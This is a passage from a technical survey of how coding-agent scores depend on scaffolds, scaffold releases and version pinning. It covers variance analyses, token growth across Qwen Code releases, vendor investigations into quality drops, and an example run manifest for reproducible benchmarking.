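Comparing the gain from fine-tuning in each scaffold is more informative. For Nebius, fine-tuning added 24.5 points in OpenHands, 19.2 in Claude Code, 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. The gain in mini-SWE-agent was only about a quarter of the gain in OpenHands, as one would expect if much of the training was specific to OpenHands. But SWE-Lego gained more in mini-SWE-agent (29.6 points) than in OpenHands (23.6). Also, the OpenHands scores for all four fine-tuned models come from their developers, whereas Thangarajah and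 colleagues ran the other scaffolds themselves, so differences in set-up could explain some of the apparent losses.

Their own training experiment avoids that problem. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful trajectories from Claude Code, each with a written plan followed by the repair, and ran the model before and after in three scaffolds:

| | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
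|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 42.8% | 46.0% | 35.4% |
| After training | 52.8% | 47.6% | 39.2% |
| Gain in points | 10.0 | 1.6 | 3.8 |

OpenCode was the better scaffold for this model before the training, and Claude Code was better afterwards. The model gained 8.4 points more in Claude Code than in OpenCode. With one run per score, the chance error of that figure is perhaps two to three points, so the interaction between training and scaffold is probably real. Thangarajah and colleagues stress that the model improved everywhere, which they take as a sign that it had learned a general planning skill. It may have, but the 1.6-point gain in OpenCode could easily be luck, and most of the benefit was in Claude Code, where the model was trained.

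Even models that cope well with several scaffolds don't work the same way in all of them. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, wrote a program that classifies each tool call, and compared two models in a general scaffold resembling SWE-agent and in their developers' own. These are the shares of all recognised edits:

| Model and scaffold | Built-in edit tool | Shell redirection | Python script |
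|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7, SWE-agent-like | 37.0% | 24.4% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 92.4% | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, SWE-agent-like | 0.5% | 14.9% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 30.9% | 7.1% | 54.6% |

In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 does nearly all its editing with the provided edit tool, and its use of built-in tools for reading files rises from 5.5% to 90.5%. GPT-5.5 mostly edits by writing short Python scripts that rewrite the file, even in Codex, which provides an edit tool. Improving the edit tool would therefore affect almost all of Opus 4.7's edits but under a third of GPT-5.5's. The classification is rough (it agreed with a panel of six models on only 69% of labels for the type of change), but differences this large should hold despite the errors. The study doesn't show what causes these patterns or how much they affect the score.

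Liu and Han also checked whether DeepSeek-V4-Flash does better in DeepSeek's own command-line scaffold. The model solved 21 of the 45 hardest tasks there, compared with 19 to 23 in the other three scaffolds. This single run was too small to rule out an advantage of several points, but it does rule out one as large as Nebius's.

### Shares of the variance

Devstral-2's interaction is so large that dividing credit between the model and the scaffold is almost meaningless for that pair of scaffolds. Other interactions may be small enough to ignore. A variance decomposition can test this by calculating the share of the variation in results that belongs to each term of the equation.

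Dan and colleagues did this for their test of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling in three scaffolds, counting each attempt as 1 or 0. With a mean resolve rate of p, the variance of such results is p(1 − p), which is 0.057 at their mean of 93.9%. Multiplying a share by 0.057 and taking the square root turns it into a standard deviation in points:

| Source | Share of the variance | Standard deviation in points |
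|---|---:|---:|
| Task | 31.7% | 13.4 |
| Model | 2.65% | 3.9 |
| Scaffold | 0.29% | 1.3 |
| Model–scaffold interaction | 0.36% | 1.4 |
| Remainder | 65.0% | 19.2 |

The scaffold accounts for only 0.29% of the variance, but the average scores of the best and worst scaffolds, OpenCode and Pi, are three points apart. The shares are small because the total variance is for single attempts, which depend heavily on the task and on luck. Over 642 tasks, most of the luck cancels out, while any advantage from the model or the scaffold remains. The useful figures for comparing agents are therefore the points and the relative sizes of the three middle rows. The model accounts for nine times as much variance as the scaffold, or three times as many points.

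The remaining 65% combines variation between reruns with any consistent differences in which tasks each model does well. Kimi K3 might be consistently good at one kind of task and Inkling at another, for example. One attempt per agent and task is not enough to separate these differences from the variation between reruns.

The interaction, at 1.4 points, is as large as the scaffold effect. Given the size of the remainder, chance alone would produce an interaction of about half a point, so most of it is probably real. The interaction comes largely from Inkling's poor result in Pi. The average effect of these scaffolds therefore does little to predict how one of them will affect a given model.

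### Why the shares don't carry over

The nine-to-one ratio depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose, because a variance measures how much the chosen items differ from one another. The ratio is therefore not a finding about models and scaffolds in general. The next table repeats the calculation on scores given earlier, including the results from *Claw-SWE-Bench* by Zheng and colleagues. All figures are standard deviations in points.

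| Scores | Models | Scaffolds | Interaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, 3 models in 3 scaffolds | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| The same without Inkling | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| *Claw-SWE-Bench*, 3 models in 7 scaffolds | 9.8 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| The same without the two weakest scaffolds | 8.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 in 2 scaffolds | 8.2 | 6.4 | 7.9 |

Removing Inkling shrinks the model effect on SWE-Bench Pro V2 to a tenth of its size and reduces its share of the variance from nine times the scaffold's to about twice. All three figures in that row are then close to what chance would produce. Removing the two weakest scaffolds from *Claw-SWE-Bench* more than halves the scaffold effect. The effects shrink even though the remaining models and scaffolds are unchanged.

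Zhang and colleagues make the bolder claim that on long tasks the scaffold causes more variance than the model. They say an experiment would refute this if it varied each while holding the other fixed and found more variance between models. Dan and colleagues' result appears to do this, but the claim covers only "comparable frontier models", and Inkling is clearly weaker than the other two. Choosing models because they are about equally good makes the variance between them small by construction, so almost any assortment of scaffolds will produce more. A fair test would need an equally strict rule for choosing the scaffolds.

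Other decompositions vary in the same way. Liu and Han cite a study by Srinivasan that used generalizability theory, a method for working out which conditions of a test cause its scores to vary. On average, the choice of agent explained under 3% of the variance in outcomes, while the tendency of particular agents to succeed at particular tasks explained 7% to 23%. The under-3% figure is close to the 3.3% that model, scaffold and their interaction together explain in Dan and colleagues' data. Given the 7% to 23% range, a good part of the 65% remainder in Dan and colleagues' data could also come from agents having different strengths.

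Hardy and colleagues applied the same theory to nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, from web browsing to scientific programming, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Models accounted for about 3.3% of the variance, scaffolds for 2.0% and their interaction for 0.9%. The scaffold estimate is uncertain because most scaffolds appear on just one benchmark, and it ranges from 0.8% to 3.7% depending on which benchmark-scaffold combination is left out.

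A larger effect in their data was the tendency of particular scaffolds to succeed at particular tasks, which accounted for 5.2% of the variance, compared with 0.4% for the same tendency in models. So a scaffold could change which tasks an agent solved without changing its total score much. Liu and Han looked for this effect among three coding scaffolds and found no sign of it. The results probably disagree because the leaderboard often pairs a generalist scaffold with a specialised one.

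A score also depends on factors other than the model and the scaffold. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested 432 configurations five times each and found that the information an agent received about its task had a larger effect than the model on every task studied. Differences between reruns of the same configuration accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores. The largest interaction was between information and model, so how much a better task description helped also depended on the model.

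### Testing for an interaction

A share of the variance doesn't show whether an interaction could be due to chance. Liu and Han tested this by checking whether the difference between two scaffolds was the same for each of the four models they ran on the easier tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The difference varied by model between OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent (p < 0.001) and between OpenCode and Claude Code (p = 0.002). The evidence that it varied was weaker for Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent (p = 0.06), the only pair for which Liu and Han were willing to report an average over the models. They also cite Starace, who found a significant interaction between model and scaffold on the information-finding benchmark GAIA. Starace registered the analysis in advance, which prevents a researcher from trying several analyses and keeping the one that works.

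### What more tasks can't fix

The interaction also limits how well any benchmark can rank models. Hardy and colleagues measure this as reliability, the share of the variance in the models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. It runs from 0 to 1:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + I/s + E/(t × s))

The benchmark runs every model on t tasks in each of s scaffolds. M is the variance between models, T is the variance from models doing better on some tasks than others, I is the variance from the interaction between model and scaffold, and E is the remaining variance. Adding tasks reduces T/t and E/(t × s), but only adding scaffolds reduces I/s.

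On the leaderboard's 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, the estimated reliability is 0.54 for ranking models and 0.99 for ranking whole agents. An agent keeps its scaffold, so for that purpose the scaffold's contribution is part of what one wants to measure. With unlimited tasks of the same kind, the figure for models would rise only to 0.55. (With just two models in both scaffolds, these are rough estimates.)

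Putting Dan and colleagues' shares into the formula, with T counted in the remainder, gives a reliability of about 0.85 for a ranking of models that all ran in one scaffold on 642 tasks. Unlimited tasks would raise it to 0.88, and running the same 642 tasks in a second scaffold would raise it to 0.92.

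## Does a newer release of a scaffold work better?

The comparisons so far treat each scaffold as one fixed program, but developers change most scaffolds every few days. In the longest controlled test of whether newer releases do better with the same model, Ben Sghaier and colleagues found no reliable gain in resolve rate and a large rise in token use.

### How often scaffolds change

They first counted the releases of five open-source scaffolds and two conventional developer tools between March 2025 and February 2026:

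| Project | Releases per week | Commits per release |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenCode | 18.0 | 13.3 |
| Codex | 12.4 | 7.4 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.3 | 14.3 |
| Qwen Code | 10.0 | 13.8 |
| OpenHands command-line tool | 1.5 | 13.4 |
| VS Code (code editor) | 0.8 | 421.4 |
| GitHub's command-line tool | 0.6 | 52.2 |

The scaffolds stand out mainly for how quickly changes reach users. VS Code's developers merged 48 commits a day, more than any of the scaffold teams, but released them in batches of hundreds. Most command-line agents also update themselves or prompt the user to update, so a developer may run different software from one day to the next without choosing to.

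Some of these counts probably include builds that few people use. Qwen Code had 288 releases in 201 days, but only about 44 were stable versions rather than previews or nightly builds. Its stable releases came out about 1.5 times a week, the same pace as the OpenHands tool. The table leaves out SWE-agent and Aider, which now change very little.

### Thirty-five releases with one model

For the main experiment, Ben Sghaier and colleagues installed 35 successive stable releases of Qwen Code, from v0.0.10 to v0.10.3. They ran the model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, on their own server, so no provider could change it during the study. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for a total of 3,500 attempts, with a limit of ten minutes per attempt. The tasks had roughly the same mix of difficulty as the full benchmark.

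The average resolve rate was 30.5%, with individual releases ranging from 23% to 39%. The best score came from one of the earliest releases, v0.0.14. The correlation between release order and resolve rate was weak (0.21) and not significant (p = 0.23).

Token use rose over time, from an average of about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones, an increase of 71%. Its correlation with release order was 0.74, too strong to be chance. The share of tasks in which the agent produced any change also ranged from 52% to 94% across releases, so the updates altered its behaviour even though they didn't make it reliably better at fixing bugs.

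Performance may still have improved modestly, even without a significant trend. A range of 16 points over 35 releases suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. With that much scatter, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points over the whole period to a gain of about 7. The range also understates how bad an update can be, because the researchers excluded v0.0.11, which would have performed much worse after a bug disabled most of its tools.

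### Are the swings in the score real?

Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the differences between releases to changes in the scaffold because the two runs of each release gave the same outcome on 87.7% of tasks, and a statistical test found no difference between the first runs and the second runs as groups. But that test shows only that neither set of runs was consistently better, not that the score of a single release is precise.

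The other 12.3% of outcomes differed between runs, and this flip rate can be used to estimate the noise. For 50 tasks, the formula given earlier, √(f/(2n)), gives a standard deviation of 3.5 points for one run and 2.5 for the average of two. If all 35 releases were equally good, their scores would still span about 10 points on average. The observed span was 16, which chance alone would produce in fewer than one study in a hundred, so some of the variation is probably real. The code may not account for all of it, since a busier server during some of the runs could have pushed more attempts past the ten-minute limit.

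Telling two particular releases apart is much harder. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so it has to reach 7 points to be significant. The largest rise from one release to the next was 7 points, from 27% in v0.5.0 to 34% in v0.5.1. But across 34 such steps, the largest rise expected from chance alone is also about 7 points.

The researchers suggest that a five-line correction to the default sampling settings, which control how the model picks each token, caused that rise. Their explanation may be right, but the score is weak evidence for it. The correction does show that the same model can behave differently in different releases, because the study used each release's own default settings.

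Some of the figures for individual releases are also unreliable. Elsewhere in the paper, v0.5.0 resolves 32.5% of tasks, down from 39.4%, but 39.4% is higher than the stated maximum for any release. Neither figure can be an average of 100 scored attempts, which would be a whole percentage. The upward trend in tokens is more reliable because it is based on the whole series of releases.

### Where the extra tokens came from

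The researchers traced some of the largest jumps to code changes. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after v0.1.4 and resolved the same share of tasks, 26%. But tokens per task rose 52%, from 216,600 to 329,900, and tool calls per task rose from 7.3 to 10.6. Two of the release's six pull requests affected the agent directly. One rewrote the tools for finding files and searching their text, and the other changed how the scaffold formats tool output before sending it to the model.

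Tokens per tool call barely changed, from about 30,000 to 31,000, so nearly all of the increase came from the agent making more calls. This suggests that the search tools mattered more, but the researchers would have had to run a version with only one of the two changes to confirm it. An unchanged agent's average cost can also vary a good deal between runs. In Liu and Han's tests of OpenCode with HY4-Preview, the second run cost a third less than the first.

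From v0.2.3 to v0.3.0, by contrast, tokens per task more than doubled, from 259,000 to 599,600. Tool calls rose by only 15%, so the scaffold used about twice as many tokens per call. This release restructured the scaffold's input and output and added support for other languages, including new text in the system prompt. The resolve rate rose from 26% to 33%, which is again at the edge of what chance could explain.

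Over the whole series, Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the growth to a longer opening prompt and more calls to the model. Between the first five releases and the last five, the opening prompt grew by about 8% and the number of calls by 18%. Those two changes don't explain the full 71% increase. If every token were resent history, 18% more calls would add 39%, and the opening prompt's contribution would grow by only 27%. The rest must come from something else, such as longer tool output or a few very long attempts. When the researchers measured each task against its own average, which keeps expensive tasks from dominating, the gap between the cheapest early releases and the most expensive late ones was about 58%.

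Unresolved attempts used an average of 697,700 tokens, compared with 258,700 for resolved ones. At a resolve rate of 30.5%, unresolved attempts account for about 86% of all the tokens in the study. A release that keeps the agent working longer on tasks it can't solve therefore costs more to run without changing the score.

Qwen Code's automated checks did not catch any of this. The project has more than 300 tests of whether the software functions correctly, but none that runs the agent on benchmark tasks or limits its token use.

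### Which components are risky to change?

Ben Sghaier and colleagues divided the scaffold into ten components and looked for links between changes to each one and changes in quality. They identify context management and the model layer, which formats requests to the model and interprets its replies, as high-risk. Adding code to context management was associated with higher token use, and adding to the model layer was associated with a lower resolve rate than in the previous release. They describe changes to security and the plug-in system as comparatively safe.

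These rankings are too weak to guide a developer. The correlations run from about 0.34 to 0.49 in size, over only 35 releases. The study's nine measures of change, ten components, three measures of quality and two kinds of analysis allow up to 540 combinations. At the usual 5% threshold, about 27 of these would look significant by chance, and the researchers report eleven. They say they corrected for multiple comparisons, but the p-values in these two tables match uncorrected ones. They also interpret a negative correlation with resolve rate as a deterioration for the model layer but as an improvement for the user interface.

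Releases in which new features made up more of the changed code tended to have higher resolve rates (a correlation of 0.44) and higher token use (0.40). But when the researchers compared each release with the one before it, the correlation with resolve rate fell to 0.16 and was no longer statistically significant, so an increase in features didn't predict a better score.

### A year-old release of Claude Code

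Liu and Han compared releases that were much further apart, using a much stronger model. They ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code 1.0.100, released on September 1, 2025, and in version 2.1.263, about a year newer. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the old release solved 34, and three runs of the new one solved 36, 35 and 35. The old release cost $0.73 per attempt, and the new one cost $1.65 on average.

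Most of the old release's saving probably comes from leaving extended thinking off by default. Its median attempt produced about a quarter as much output as the new release's. The small difference in score therefore reflects both a year of scaffold changes and a change in how much the model reasons.

A larger effect is still possible, because the old release ran only once and there were so few tasks that a true loss of around ten points would be compatible with the result. The two releases differed on 9% of outcomes, twice as often as repeated runs of the new release differed from each other, but these counts are too small to prove that the old release solves different tasks.

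Both experiments isolated the scaffold's effect by keeping the model fixed, but developers often update a scaffold to suit a new model. OpenHands' redesign, for example, left Claude Sonnet 4's score unchanged but raised that of the newer Sonnet 4.5, whose extended thinking the old version did not support. A team that stays with an old model therefore has less to gain from updating than one that switches to a new one. Many updates also have nothing to do with solving benchmark tasks. Adding another interface language can help users without affecting the resolve rate.

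### Quality drops that vendors investigated

Users who notice a decline often blame the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from the spring of 2026 in which the cause was the scaffold. The company traced the complaints to three changes and found that its API, through which other programs use the same models, was unaffected:

| Introduced | Change | Resolved |
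|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | April 7 |
| March 26 | Old reasoning removed from the history after an idle hour, with a bug | April 10 |
| April 16 | Instruction in the system prompt to write less | April 20 |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately. Users had complained that the program seemed to freeze while the model reasoned, and internal tests showed only slightly worse results at medium effort. Most users kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Anthropic reversed the change after users said they preferred the better answers.

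The second change was supposed to remove old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the scaffold removed it on every turn after that, and the model gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change passed code reviews and automated tests. Benchmark runs probably wouldn't have triggered the bug either, because an agent rarely sits idle for an hour mid-task.

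The third told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and set a similar limit on final answers. Several weeks of internal testing found no problem. When Anthropic later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Detecting a three-point drop takes about four runs of each version, or 4,000 attempts in total, given the run-to-run variation typical of SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt.

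A similar investigation at OpenAI found much less. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team responded to complaints that the agent had got worse. The team tested every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onwards. Performance was equal on several tests, and token use fell by about 10% from version 0.45, after improvements to the tool that applies patches. Newer releases therefore don't always use more tokens. The team also found that two months of prompt changes had not caused a decline.

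The team found that quality fell as the scaffold summarised a session's history more often, and that a growing share of sessions included such summaries. Some of the perceived decline may have come from people having longer conversations with the same software. Other faults were outside the scaffold, such as slightly worse results on some older hardware.

The tests also missed at least one fault in the scaffold. Fitch, the user who found it, traces it in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* to a security measure that first shipped in version 0.43.0 on October 1, 2025. On some machines, commands started by Codex ran with different environment variables from those in the user's shell, and programs fell back to other behaviour without an error message. By Fitch's account, which links to the public issue and the fix, this happened only in release builds and only with certain environments. OpenAI's tests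 that month included the affected version, but Fitch did not report the cause until January 8, 2026, and the fix came in version 0.80.0. A standard test environment without the affected settings would not reveal such a fault, however many tasks it contained.

### What the release notes of the three scaffolds show

The release notes of SWE-agent, OpenHands and Aider rarely include before-and-after scores, and the clearest ones are old. Aider's *Release history* reports that better prompts in version 0.18.0 raised the scores of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 from 47% to 51% on one measure and from 64% to 71% on the other. These are probably the scores after one and two attempts at Aider's original 133 exercises. If so, the second gain is about nine exercises, which suggests an improvement but does not establish one without reruns.

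The next release, 0.19.0, introduced the unified diff format that tripled GPT-4 Turbo's score on Gauthier's refactoring tasks. Aider presents the format as a cure for "lazy" comments in place of code, and its *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo less lazy* reports that the number of tasks with such comments fell from 12 to 4. That drop can explain at most eight of the roughly 36 extra successes, so the format must have helped in other ways too. Gauthier also designed the tasks to provoke these comments, so the gain is weak evidence of how much the format helps with ordinary work.

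OpenHands reported scores of 53% on SWE-bench Verified and 41.7% on SWE-bench Lite with version 0.12.0 in late 2024. Its agent had earlier scored 26.0% on Lite. The announcement of CodeAct 2.1, its new agent from the same period, lists a new Claude 3.5 model, a switch to tool calls, and fixes to how the agent moves between directories. OpenHands made all three changes together, so the improvement can't be credited to the scaffold. More recent release notes often contain no scores. Those for version 1.4.0, from February 2026, list support for one more model and a fix for a false error message, but no benchmark result.

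The SWE-bench team warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's text, while version 2 uses tool calls. The team also set the temperature to 0 for version 1 wherever the model allowed it, but leaves it at the provider's default for version 2. The temperature change alone could have a large effect on some models' scores. DeepSWE-preview, for example, lost 11 points at temperature 0 in nano-agent.

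The SWE-bench team expects only minor differences within version 2, because the team makes general fixes and doesn't tune the scaffold for higher scores. Epoch AI also doesn't expect three small updates to its scaffold in February and March 2026 to affect existing scores. These expectations are reasonable for a small, stable program, but neither team reports a before-and-after run to confirm them. Anyone choosing between two releases can run each at least twice with the same model on the same tasks, as long as the older release is pinned so that it can't update itself.

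## What has to be pinned before a comparison can be repeated?

Pinning a scaffold means fixing it to one exact version, so that it can't update itself and other people can install the same program. How well this works depends on the kind of identifier the researcher records. Most of the examples below involve LiteLLM, a library that mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands and many other programs use to call models.

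| Identifier | Example | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Version range, or no version | `litellm>=1.80` | Almost nothing, because the installer normally takes the newest release in the range |
| Exact release | `litellm==1.110.4` | One release of one package, for as long as the package index offers it |
| Git tag | `v1.110.4` | Whichever commit has that label today |
| Commit hash | `35f21b5…` | One exact state of a project's source files |
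| Lock file | `uv.lock` | The exact release of every package installed, usually with checksums |
| Image tag | `openhands:0.50` | Whichever container image has that label today |
| Image digest | `openhands@sha256:…` | One exact container image, including its operating system and installed software |

Git calculates a commit hash from the project's files and history, so any change produces a different hash. A tag is a label that maintainers can move to another commit. BerriAI's *litellm 1.110.4* (2026), LiteLLM's package page, recommends using a commit hash rather than a tag to check the signatures on its images, because a tag is only as reliable as the rules that protect it. Image tags can also be moved, whereas an image digest is calculated from the image's contents.

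Each identifier pins only the item it refers to. A scaffold's commit hash fixes its code, but dependency versions can still change between installs unless the repository also contains a lock file.

### How two people end up with different programs

The simplest way to end up with different versions of a scaffold is to follow the same installation instructions on different days. The command that Lieret and Jimenez give for mini-SWE-agent, `pip install mini-swe-agent`, doesn't specify a version. It installed 2.2.8 in April 2026 and 2.3.0 from May 21. The release on mini-swe-agent's page, *The minimal AI software engineering agent*, is 2.2.8.

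Container commands can have the same problem. In an early SWE-agent README, Yang and colleagues told users to run two images tagged `latest`. An OpenHands README uses the version tag 0.50, but its start command includes `--pull=always`, so Docker checks for a new image every time. If the developers move the tag, the user's next session runs different software.

Pinning only the scaffold doesn't solve this. Suppose two researchers install mini-SWE-agent 2.4.6, and its package accepts any recent release of LiteLLM. The first installs it on November 10, 2026 and gets LiteLLM 1.108.5. The second installs it on November 25 and gets 1.110.4. Between those dates, BerriAI published at least 27 stable releases across several version lines. Most probably make no difference to a coding agent, but LiteLLM translates every request into the provider's format, so a changed default could alter what the model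 receives even though both researchers would report the same scaffold version.

An open version range can also install a malicious release. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), two malicious releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, were on PyPI for about 40 minutes on March 24. Anyone who installed the newest version in that time could have received one. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a university notice based on the developers' statement, says users of the official Docker image were not affected because its build pins the dependencies. PyPI and the LiteLLM team deleted both releases the same day (LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026)). An exact release number can therefore stop working, so a team that wants to repeat a run years later should keep its own copies of the packages and images.

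### What needs a version

Pinning a scaffold's release number usually fixes its built-in prompts, but the scaffold may choose among several. Liu and Han note that OpenCode selects its system prompt by matching the model's name against a pattern, so renaming the model could change its instructions. Settings left over from earlier work can also affect a run. Liu and Han gave Claude Code a fresh configuration directory for every attempt.

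Some scaffolds download other programs after installation. OpenCode fetches its search program, ripgrep, when it first needs to use it, so OpenCode's version number doesn't establish which version of ripgrep the agent used. Liu and Han put ripgrep in place beforehand.

A comparison should identify the model by a dated name or another fixed identifier. In early 2024, "GPT-4 Turbo in Aider" could mean either of two models. Version 0.23.0 accepted the dated name `gpt-4-0125-preview` and OpenAI's alias `gpt-4-turbo-preview`, while Aider's own shortcut `--4turbo` still selected the older `gpt-4-1106-preview`. The next release changed the default version of GPT-3.5, according to Aider's release history. For an open model, the comparison should also name the provider, since companies can serve the same weights in different number formats.

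Sampling and reasoning settings are hard to record because the settings a scaffold requests may differ from those the model uses. In Liu and Han's study, Claude Code requested extra-high effort from the two Qwen models, but the server ignored the request. HY4-Preview's service turns reasoning on if the request doesn't include a reasoning setting. A record of "no setting sent" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the provider's default.

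Benchmarks also change while keeping the same name. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, even the 251 tasks that Dan and colleagues didn't repair individually have a new grader, which can be enough to change a score. The old grader couldn't apply the hidden tests if the agent had edited certain test files, and Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost a total of 44 attempts this way. With the new grader, they lost none for this reason.

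Each task also has its own container image, and an old image can conflict with a new scaffold. Pi and OpenCode failed to install on some of the SWE-Bench Pro images because the operating systems were too old. Dan and colleagues added the missing system packages and ran every agent on the same patched images. The patched images need new digests, but digests don't pin everything, because 32 of the tasks download dependencies during grading.

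The grader and the program that orchestrates the runs have their own release numbers. EvalScope's *SWE-bench Verified Mini Agentic* tells users to install version 4.1.0 of the `swebench` package, which pins the grader. But EvalScope builds or pulls the task images automatically, so users have to record the image digests themselves. The scaffold also needs an exact name. EvalScope, for example, runs its own loop modelled on mini-SWE-agent's configuration, so its scores aren't scores for mini-SWE-agent.

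### A manifest for one OpenHands run

A manifest is a file that lists all of this. The example below is for a planned run of OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified with a model on the team's own server. Angle brackets mark values that the team has to read from its own machines.

```yaml
run:
  id: openhands-qwen-01
  started: 2026-12-01
  uncommitted_changes: none
scaffold:
  package: openhands-sdk 1.55.1
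  wheel_sha256: 59c8c12417d42a349a199f38ab8d4b71c10d6863268f828e91200d54d049b4c3
  tools: [terminal, file editor, task tracker]
  thinking_tool: off
  system_prompt_sha256: <hash of the prompt as sent>
  condenser: {max_events: 120, keep_first: 4, model: same as agent}
  config_commit: <hash in the team's repository>
dependencies:
  python: <exact release>
  litellm: 1.110.4
  lock_file_sha256: <hash>
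model:
  name: Qwen3.8-27B
  weights_commit: <hash>
  server: vLLM 0.27.1, bfloat16
  gpus: <type and number>
  context_window: 131072
  sampling: {temperature: 1.0, top_p: 0.95, seed: not set}
  reasoning: on
  fallback_models: none
benchmark:
  name: SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks
  dataset_commit: <hash>
  task_images: images.txt, one digest per task
  grader: swebench 4.1.0
orchestration:
  program: Harbor 0.22.0
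  adapter_commit: <hash>
  limits: {steps: 300, minutes: 50, parallel_tasks: 8}
  network: model server only
```

The release numbers are real, but the sampling values and limits are examples. The SDK's checksum comes from OpenHands' page on PyPI, and the installer can check the downloaded file against it. LiteLLM 1.110.4 was the newest stable release on November 25. If the SDK requires a different version, the lock file will contain it, and the manifest should be changed to match.

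The thinking tool setting and the system prompt hash are easy to forget. An OpenHands release made the thinking tool optional, so the default depends on the version. The hash should be computed from the text the scaffold actually sent, which includes anything it inserted at the last moment.

A manifest for a hosted model would list the provider, the dated model name, the API address and the dates of the run instead of the weights, server and GPUs. For SWE-agent, the hash of its single configuration file would replace the entries for the tools, system prompt and condenser. An Aider manifest would need the edit format, the size of the repository map and a copy of any script that answers Aider's questions.

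### What Aider and recent papers record

Aider's developer automated much of this record-keeping years ago. The README for Aider's benchmark shows the report that the program writes after each run, which lists the model, edit format, command, date, Aider version and commit hash. If the code has uncommitted changes, the program adds "(dirty)" to the hash. The hash then identifies only the last commit, so nobody else can obtain the code that ran.

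Repeating a run requires knowing the benchmark's version as well as the model, edit format and commit hash. According to Aider's benchmark README, the last three should be enough to reproduce a run reliably, but its sample report contains an error that a version field would have made obvious. The report lists 225 exercises and scores of 57.1% after one attempt and 77.4% after two. Neither percentage is possible with 225 exercises, but 76 and 103 out of 133 give those figures. The report is dated July 2024, five months before the 225-exercise benchmark existed, so someone probably updated the count in the README and left the old scores.

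The commit hash doesn't cover the current exercises, either, because they are in a separate repository. The setup instructions tell users to copy that repository but don't specify a commit. The sample also lists the model as `claude-3.5-sonnet`, a name Anthropic later used for a second model.

Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require the model, the scaffold version, a hash of the environment and the dataset version. Those requirements would cover the exercises but not the reasoning effort, the provider or the grader. The SWE-bench leaderboard for mini-SWE-agent lists the scaffold's release number, which the SWE-bench team matches to a tag in the repository. A new release number doesn't necessarily mean that anything relevant has changed, because the repository also contains components the benchmark doesn't use.

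Recent papers report more detail. Dan and colleagues give version numbers for Claude Code (2.1.278), Codex (0.155.1), mini-SWE-agent (2.4.6), Pi (0.85.0) and OpenCode (1.18.29), as well as for Harbor (0.22.0), which orchestrated the runs, and Modal (1.5.5), the cloud service that hosted them. They also release the exact command-line options and the grade of every attempt.

Liu and Han read the scaffold's version from every scored attempt, which is safer than copying it from the installation script. They found that their main Claude Code results came from releases between 2.1.259 and 2.1.273, except those for Claude Opus 5.5, which came from 2.1.280. Reporting only "Claude Code 2.1" would have hidden those differences. Their main OpenCode results came from two adjacent releases, 1.18.30 and 1.18.31.

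### What pinning can't fix

A researcher can pin a hosted model's name but can't keep the provider from changing or withdrawing the model. DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash, and Liu and Han tested the two separately. In OpenCode, V4.1-Flash solved eight more of the 45 hardest tasks than V4-Flash, but in mini-SWE-agent it did no better. If DeepSeek had kept the old name, anyone who ran both scaffolds before and after the change might have concluded that OpenCode had improved by 18 percentage points.

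Requests can also go to a different model from the one the researcher named. LiteLLM can retry a failed request on another deployment, and it has a router that chooses a model for each prompt. In BerriAI's example, the model name is `auto`, and the router sends simple prompts to one GPT model and complex ones to another. Researchers should turn these features off for benchmark runs and save the model name returned with each reply. The returned name may still not reveal a change in the provider's hardware or number format.

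Downloading an open model's weights removes most of these risks, but sampling is still random, and rounding can still vary with the server's load. Two runs with the same perfect manifest can therefore get different scores, though both scores come from the same distribution.

### Repeating, reproducing and confirming a result

Repeating a run means executing the same software on the same tasks with the same settings. The manifest makes this possible, and anyone can check it before looking at a score. OpenHands released *mlsys26 artifact v1* for this purpose. It freezes the SDK version used in the developers' paper, along with the scripts for key experiments and the recorded events. The developers warn that the main branch may differ. Anyone can use the release to repeat the measurements of how fast the SDK stores events, but repeating the scores for hosted models also requires the vendors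 to still offer those models.

A rerun reproduces a score if the two differ by no more than chance would explain. At a flip rate of 13%, the difference between two runs on 500 tasks has a standard deviation of √(0.13/500), or 1.6 points. If the original score was 70.0%, a rerun between about 66.8% and 73.2% is within two standard deviations of it. On 45 tasks that margin grows to more than 10 points, so almost any similar agent would score within it.

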